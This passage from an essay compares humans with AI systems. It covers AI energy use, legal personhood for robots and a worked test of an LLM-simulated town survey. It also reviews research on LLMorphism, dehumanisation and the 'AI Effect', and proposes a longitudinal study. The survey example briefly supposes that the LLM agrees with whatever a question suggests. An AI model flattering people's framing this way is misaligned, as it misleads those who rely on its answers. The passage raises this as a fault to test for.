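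Double counting is also a problem. If the calculation includes the food that raised the translator, it should also include the food that raised the people whose translations the model learned from. It would be simpler to compare the extra energy each needs for the same task. For the model, that would include the electricity used to produce its answer and a fraction of the energy used to train it. The model might well use less energy on some tasks, which would be a good reason to use it for them. But it wouldn't follow that all the energy used for AI is worthwhile, since much of it goes to tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

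### Legal personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would be responsible for the damage they cause. Utah, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that forbids its authorities to recognise AI as a legal person.

A legal person doesn't need a mind. The law treats companies as persons so that they can own property, make contracts and appear in court. We therefore can't conclude by projection that an AI system should be a legal person because it talks and decides like a human, or by reduction that it can never be one because it is only code.

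Both sides of the debate over legal personhood for robots have better arguments. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, who needs £40,000 in compensation. If the robot is a legal person with £500 in its account, its manufacturer may tell the cyclist to sue the robot. This is a strong reason to refuse it personhood, however intelligent it is. Supporters can answer that the law could require every such robot to carry insurance, and that the cyclist might then be paid sooner than after a long dispute about whether the manufacturer, the owner or the programmer was at fault. Lawmakers can decide by asking which arrangement compensates victims and encourages manufacturers to be careful.

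Freire and colleagues cite research by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A manufacturer may therefore prefer to call its robot an independent agent when the robot injures someone, but a mere tool when a regulator asks whether it is under control.

Moral status is a separate question from legal personhood. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* points out that a conscious AI would have moral status and the potential to suffer, and might therefore have rights. It also warns that companies could exploit people who wrongly believe their AI companions have feelings. So a mistake in either direction could do harm. But a ban on legal personhood doesn't require anyone to deny that machines could suffer. Most legal systems don't treat dogs as persons,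 yet many punish cruelty to dogs.

### Questions for testing a comparison

Anyone who hears that a machine is, or isn't, like a human being can ask five questions:

1. Which feature does the comparison concern, and does it concern the task, the procedure or the physical parts?
2. Did the people and the machine face matching conditions?
3. What else could explain the result, and how could one find out?
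4. Would the argument still seem convincing if someone applied it to humans?
5. Does the decision depend on this feature or on something else?

Suppose a town council wants to know whether residents would accept a parking charge. A firm offers it a survey of 1,000 residents simulated by an LLM, and says they "answer as real people do". In the survey, 62 per cent approve of the charge.

The firm's claim is about the task of giving the same answers as residents. Even if the LLM can do this, it may not reach its answers the way residents would, so the council shouldn't rely on it to explain *why* people object.

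The firm says its simulated people's answers matched those of real people in national surveys. But those surveys may have been in the LLM's training text, and they asked about well-known national issues. The council is asking about a new charge in one town, where the only car park is next to the hospital. A fair test would use a recent local question whose results couldn't have been in the LLM's training text.

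The LLM's answers may also favour the charge because its developers trained it to be agreeable. The council could ask the firm to repeat the survey with the question "Should parking remain free?" If about 38 per cent of the answers are yes, the simulated residents are at least consistent. If 62 per cent are yes again, the LLM probably tends to agree with whatever the question suggests.

Real people also tend to agree with leading questions, so it would be unfair to reject the LLM for a fault that residents share. The council could show one version to half of a few hundred residents and the other version to the rest, then compare the size of the effect with the LLM's.

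Finally, the council may want more than a forecast. Residents might expect a chance to object before they have to pay, and even an accurate simulation can't give them one. If so, the council could use the simulated answers to find confusing questions in its draft survey, then send the corrected version to residents.

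## Whether comparison with machines changes how people see humans

Some writers fear that people who get used to comparing humans with machines will start to see less in one another. On this view, projection and reduction reinforce each other, because once a chatbot seems to have a mind, having a mind seems to involve no more than what a chatbot does. Psychologists have begun to test parts of this claim, with mixed results.

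### LLMorphism

Capraro coined "LLMorphism" for the "biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". The term is narrower than mechanomorphism, which also covers likening people to clocks or engines. He thinks people may come to this belief by reversing a familiar inference. They used to treat fluent language as a sign of a human mind, and now that LLMs are fluent too, they may infer that human minds work like LLMs.

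Capraro proposes two mechanisms. In the first, analogical transfer, people notice that two things are alike in one respect and infer that they are alike in others. A teacher who can't tell her pupils' essays from a chatbot's may begin to think that the pupils also write by picking likely next words. The second, metaphorical availability, requires only that people hear a certain vocabulary. People have long described the mind in terms of the technology of their day, from hydraulics to computers, and LLMs provide new terms. A man who gets a name wrong says he "hallucinated" it, and a mother says there was too much football in her son's "training data". Sam Altman's comparison between raising a person and training a model is another example. Most such remarks are half joking, but Capraro suspects that they can become people's ordinary way of describing thought.

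Capraro distinguishes LLMorphism from two scientific theories it resembles. One is computationalism, the computational theory of mind, which he takes in its classic, rule-based form. Someone can accept that theory without believing that people think as LLMs do. But an LLM is a computer program, so anyone who believes that the mind works like an LLM is committed to computationalism in a broad sense.

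Predictive processing is easier to confuse with LLMorphism because both involve prediction. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. If you pick up a milk carton that you wrongly think is full, your arm jerks upwards because your brain had prepared for a heavier one. This prediction is about the world and your own body, and it guides a movement, whereas an LLM predicts text. People also anticipate the next word when they listen, and Capraro cites research in which next-word prediction partly accounted for the brain's responses to language. But he objects to treating next-word prediction as an account of thought in general.

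The word "biased" in his definition raises the same kind of problem as Hofkirchner's definition of conflation. If psychologists discovered that people do produce sentences much as LLMs do, the belief would be partly true, and it would be odd to call it a bias. Capraro can answer that people are biased in how they reach the belief, because they infer a similar mechanism from similar output. But then researchers can't detect LLMorphism just by asking people whether they agree that thought is a kind of prediction, because a neuroscientist might agree after years of reading about experiments, without inferring anything from a chatbot's output.

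Capraro does want to develop a questionnaire, and he suggests four beliefs that it might measure:

- speaking and thinking are forms of next-word prediction
- learning is the extraction of statistical patterns, and creativity is recombination
- people's explanations of themselves are stories they make up afterwards
- reasoning aims at plausible answers and not at true ones

Each exaggerates a research finding. For instance, people sometimes misreport why they chose something, but it doesn't follow that they always do.

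He also lists harms that might follow if LLMorphism spread. Employers who already see workers as producers of text might find it natural to replace them. Doctors might pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look, and so miss that an articulate patient is getting worse. Capraro presents all of these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He expects some people to resist it, including nurses, who deal every day with aspects of human life that text doesn't capture, and people who believe in a soul.

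### Mechanistic dehumanisation

Psychologists have studied a related phenomenon, dehumanisation, for much longer. In 2006 Nick Haslam distinguished two ways of denying that someone is fully human. In animalistic dehumanisation, people see others as lacking what separates humans from animals, such as self-restraint. In mechanistic dehumanisation, they see others as lacking warmth, emotion and depth, as if they were objects or machines. In one item of a common questionnaire, respondents rate how far a person seems "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

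This is very different from a mechanistic theory of mind. A neuroscientist who thinks grief is a process in the brain has a theory about everyone, including herself, and it implies that her bereaved colleague is grieving. A manager who calls the same colleague a robot and expects him back at work the day after the funeral denies or ignores the grief. The manager may have no theory about how minds work, and may even believe that his colleague has an immortal soul.

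LLMorphism falls somewhere between the two. Capraro notes that it needn't involve contempt or the denial of anyone's worth, and that people can apply it to themselves. But it goes further than the view that the mind is some kind of mechanism, because it likens the mind to a mechanism that may have no feelings. It could therefore lead to mechanistic dehumanisation, and experimenters can test whether it does.

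### Experiments on human-like AI

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested whether AI that seems emotional makes people seem less human. They expected this because of assimilation, in which thinking about one example shifts people's view of the whole group towards it. For instance, people trust politicians in general less when they think about one involved in a scandal. Kim and McGill reasoned that people might likewise include a machine with apparent feelings in their picture of humanity. Since people still credit such a machine with much less mind than a human, including it would lead them to see humans as having less mind.

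The researchers recruited participants online for five experiments and registered their plans in advance. In the first, participants watched the same humanoid robot either dance to music or do parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). They then said how much they would support giving factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear tracking wristbands. The table gives the main comparisons. The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. At an effect size of 0.3, about 62 per cent of one group would score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

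| Participants | More emotional AI | Comparison | What they rated | Averages | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Dancing robot | Parkour robot | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 and 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 451, in four groups | Dancing robot | Parkour robot | Dehumanisation of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.32 and 2.99 | 0.32 |
| The same 451 | Dancing robot with superhuman vision | Parkour robot with superhuman vision | The same | 2.83 and 3.16 | −0.37 |
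| 651, in three groups | Therapy program | Survey program | Mechanistic dehumanisation (1 to 7) | 3.13 and 2.77 | 0.26 |
| 280 | Article on AI's emotional skill | Article on its emotional limits | Humanness of a random stranger (0 to 100) | 77.8 and 83.4 | 0.27 |
| 331 | Assistant that adapts to customers' moods | Assistant that summarises their details | Humanness of a call-centre operator (0 to 100) | 83.7 and 88.3 | 0.23 |

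The last two experiments also measured behaviour. In one, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose whether they would rather have a chance to win a $25 gift card for Amazon or for Costco. Of those who had read about AI's emotional skill, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read about its limits. In the other, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. Of those who had read about the assistant that adapts to moods, 37 per cent donated, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read about the other assistant.

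The reversal in the second experiment is the most informative result. When the description added that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, people who had watched it dance dehumanised others less than people who had watched it do parkour. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In an earlier study of sport, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, who was too extreme an example to identify with. The reversal also counts against the idea that people simply feel worthless beside an impressive machine, because the more impressive robot should then have made them dehumanise others more.

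The kind of ability mattered too. Dehumanisation scores were about the same for a program that made brilliant medical diagnoses but showed no emotional skill as for the survey program (2.92 and 2.86 on the full scale). Kim and McGill add that emotional AI led only to mechanistic dehumanisation, not the animalistic kind, but this is less certain. Animalistic scores also rose, from 2.94 to 3.10, and the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the effect on the two kinds may not differ much.

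Participants hardly took these machines for people. Even the dancing robot scored only 1.76 out of 7 for emotion, compared with 1.45 for the same robot doing parkour. If the explanation is right, a very slight projection is enough to lower people's view of humans a little.

It is harder to say whether Kim and McGill's explanation is right. They propose that AI seems more human, people therefore seem less human, and the conditions in which people work therefore matter less. They estimated how much of the effect on gift cards came through this chain. On the scale of their analysis, the whole effect was 0.51 and the part that came through the chain was 0.04. For donations, the figures were 0.54 and 0.03. The two figures in each pair are only roughly comparable, and answers on a single slider are a crude measure, which tends to make the second figure too small. Still, the results leave a lot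 of room for other explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI may have made readers feel more favorable toward a technology company like Amazon. In the donation experiment, the comparison group read that the assistant would save customers from repeating themselves when they reached a human operator, which may have reminded them of the operators' work.

LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) relays advice from the research that companies should stress what is non-human about their AI and remind customers when they are talking to a real person. The finding about the robot with X-ray vision gives the first suggestion some support. Kim and McGill say the reminders need further testing.

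### The AI Effect

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, found what looks like the opposite reaction. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI also had to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctive of humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. They rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by a much wider margin on the distinctive ones.

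Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rate how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. They did not rate logic or language as less essential, which surprised the researchers. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. In their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report a total of nearly 5,000 participants in four experiments and call the result the "AI Effect".

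They explain it by social identity. People define their own group partly by contrast with other groups, and AI may have become one of those groups. Monin had noticed that after each advance in AI, people dismissed it as mimicry and pattern matching, not real intelligence, and forgot that humans learn by imitation too. Capraro fears that AI will make people think too little of the human mind, but this reaction leads people to insist that humans are different from machines.

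Another possible, more mundane explanation is that participants who had read about AI understood the question as asking what sets humans apart from *AI*. Similarly, someone asked what is essential to a bicycle will probably mention the pedals if she has just read about motorcycles, and may mention the wheels if she has just read about boats, without having changed her idea of a bicycle. If participants understood the question this way, the effect could wear off as soon as they thought about something else.

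All the experiments took place before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use LLMs regularly still react this way. No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a related study, *Moving the Goal Posts*, examined discussions in Reddit art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet, and found that after ChatGPT's release, writers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who first judged a sculpture made by AI also gave such criteria more weight when they then judged one made by a human.

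### Whether the two findings conflict

Santoro and Monin asked which attributes matter most to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much humanity people actually have. Someone could easily come to think both that warmth is what makes us human and that most people are rather cold.

The first change could even cause the second. Suppose a woman rates a call-centre operator 6 out of 7 for logic and 4 for warmth. If she counts the two equally, his overall score is 5. If she then reads about AI and decides that warmth counts three times as much as logic, his score falls to 4.5, although her ratings of his logic and warmth haven't changed. An operator who scored 4 for logic and 6 for warmth would rise from 5 to 5.5. On this account, the AI Effect would lead people to think more highly of those who seem warm and less highly of those who seem reserved or have to read from a script.

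The teams also told people different things about AI. Kim and McGill found dehumanisation when the machine appeared to have emotional skill and was otherwise comparable to a person, which may have led participants to include it in their idea of humanity. People told about AI's general progress would be less likely to include it, because most people at the time credited AI with logic and memory but not with love. This explanation fits both sets of results but is incomplete. If a clever, unemotional machine makes people value humanity more, the diagnosis program should have produced less dehumanisation than the survey program, and it didn't. An experiment could resolve much of this by showing people either an emotional AI or a purely clever one, and then asking both teams' questions.

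Other evidence doesn't yet favour either side. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung summarises a study in which people who had encountered ChatGPT questioned whether the human mind was unique in its abilities and its capacity to feel. This looks closer to what Capraro predicts than to the AI Effect. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who anthropomorphised more also tended to dehumanise others more. But those were correlations, and loneliness, for example, might lead people to do both. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, one participant wondered whether some people were automatons because their thinking seemed so "disconnected". That remark is closer to mechanistic dehumanisation than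 to LLMorphism, since it singles out some people as unlike the rest.

None of these studies measured whether people think that human thought works like an LLM. Someone could rate strangers as warm and deep, or as cold, whether or not she believes that her own sentences come from next-word prediction.

### A study that would test LLMorphism

A proper test would have to follow people for months, because Capraro's claim is about what happens as LLMs become part of ordinary life, which a five-minute video can't reproduce. It would also have to randomly assign who uses LLMs. Otherwise, if heavy users held more LLMorphic beliefs, researchers couldn't tell whether using chatbots had produced those beliefs or people with those beliefs were more drawn to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) uses this kind of design to study companion chatbots, and an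 Oxford Internet Institute project is using it to study whether prolonged use of LLMs changes how people see one another.

To test LLMorphism, researchers should separate Capraro's two mechanisms, analogical transfer and metaphor. They could recruit adults who seldom use LLMs and divide them into four groups for six months. Two groups would use a chatbot every day for writing and advice, and two would do the same tasks with a search engine that gives no AI answers. Within each pair, one group would receive weekly articles about everyday psychology that describe thought in terms of prompts, training data and prediction, while the other would receive the same articles in ordinary language. If analogical transfer produces LLMorphic beliefs, using the chatbot should increase them even among people who read the ordinary articles. If metaphors are enough, the articles with LLM terms should increase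 those beliefs even among people who use the search engine.

Kim and McGill's effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and effects outside the laboratory are often smaller. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 at the usual significance threshold, the researchers need about 392 people on each side of a comparison. Each of the two main comparisons can use all four groups, so 784 people in total would be enough. If a fifth drop out, the study would need to start with 980. Testing whether the two mechanisms strengthen each other would take many more people.

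Participants would answer Capraro's questionnaire at the start, every month, and again some time after the study ended, to see whether any change lasted. They would also rate how much mind the chatbot has, and how warm and deep they and other people are. The self-ratings matter because Kim and McGill measured only views of other people, and think people might defend their own humanity more strongly. If projection leads to reduction, people who come to see more mind in the chatbot in the second month should show more LLMorphic beliefs in the third or fourth.

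The researchers should also ask people why they hold these beliefs, and then show them differences between humans and LLMs, such as how children learn to speak. Capraro expects such differences to weaken LLMorphism. Someone who drops the belief after hearing them had probably inferred too much from fluent language. Capraro also accepts that people who understand LLMs better may become less inclined to see themselves in them, so the result might be the opposite of what he fears.

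### Belief and treatment

Even if the study found that chatbots make people more likely to regard human thought as mechanical, that finding would leave open whether people treat one another worse as a result, and whether they would have any reason to.

The belief that people are mechanisms implies nothing about how they deserve to be treated. A nurse who thinks pain is a process in the nervous system has as much reason to relieve it as a nurse who thinks it belongs to the soul. The first nurse would need another premise to conclude that the patient's pain matters less, such as that only non-physical suffering counts, which a mechanist has no reason to accept. The opposite belief does not guarantee kindness either, since many nineteenth-century mill owners who were sure that their workers had immortal souls put children to work for twelve hours a day.

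A belief can make someone callous without justifying the callousness. After seeing a dancing robot, Kim and McGill's participants were a little more willing to accept capsule rooms for workers, although the robot was no reason to accept such rooms and had not made participants like people any less. If LLMorphic beliefs had a similar effect, teachers and journalists would have a good reason to be careful about how they describe the mind, but the effect would not be evidence that the beliefs are false.

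Capraro accepts that explaining people's behaviour mechanically is compatible with holding them responsible for it, but he worries about such explanations replacing other questions. When an employee misses a deadline, his manager may learn something by asking what resources he had and how tired he was. She also needs to ask whether he had promised to finish on time and how he accounts for the delay.
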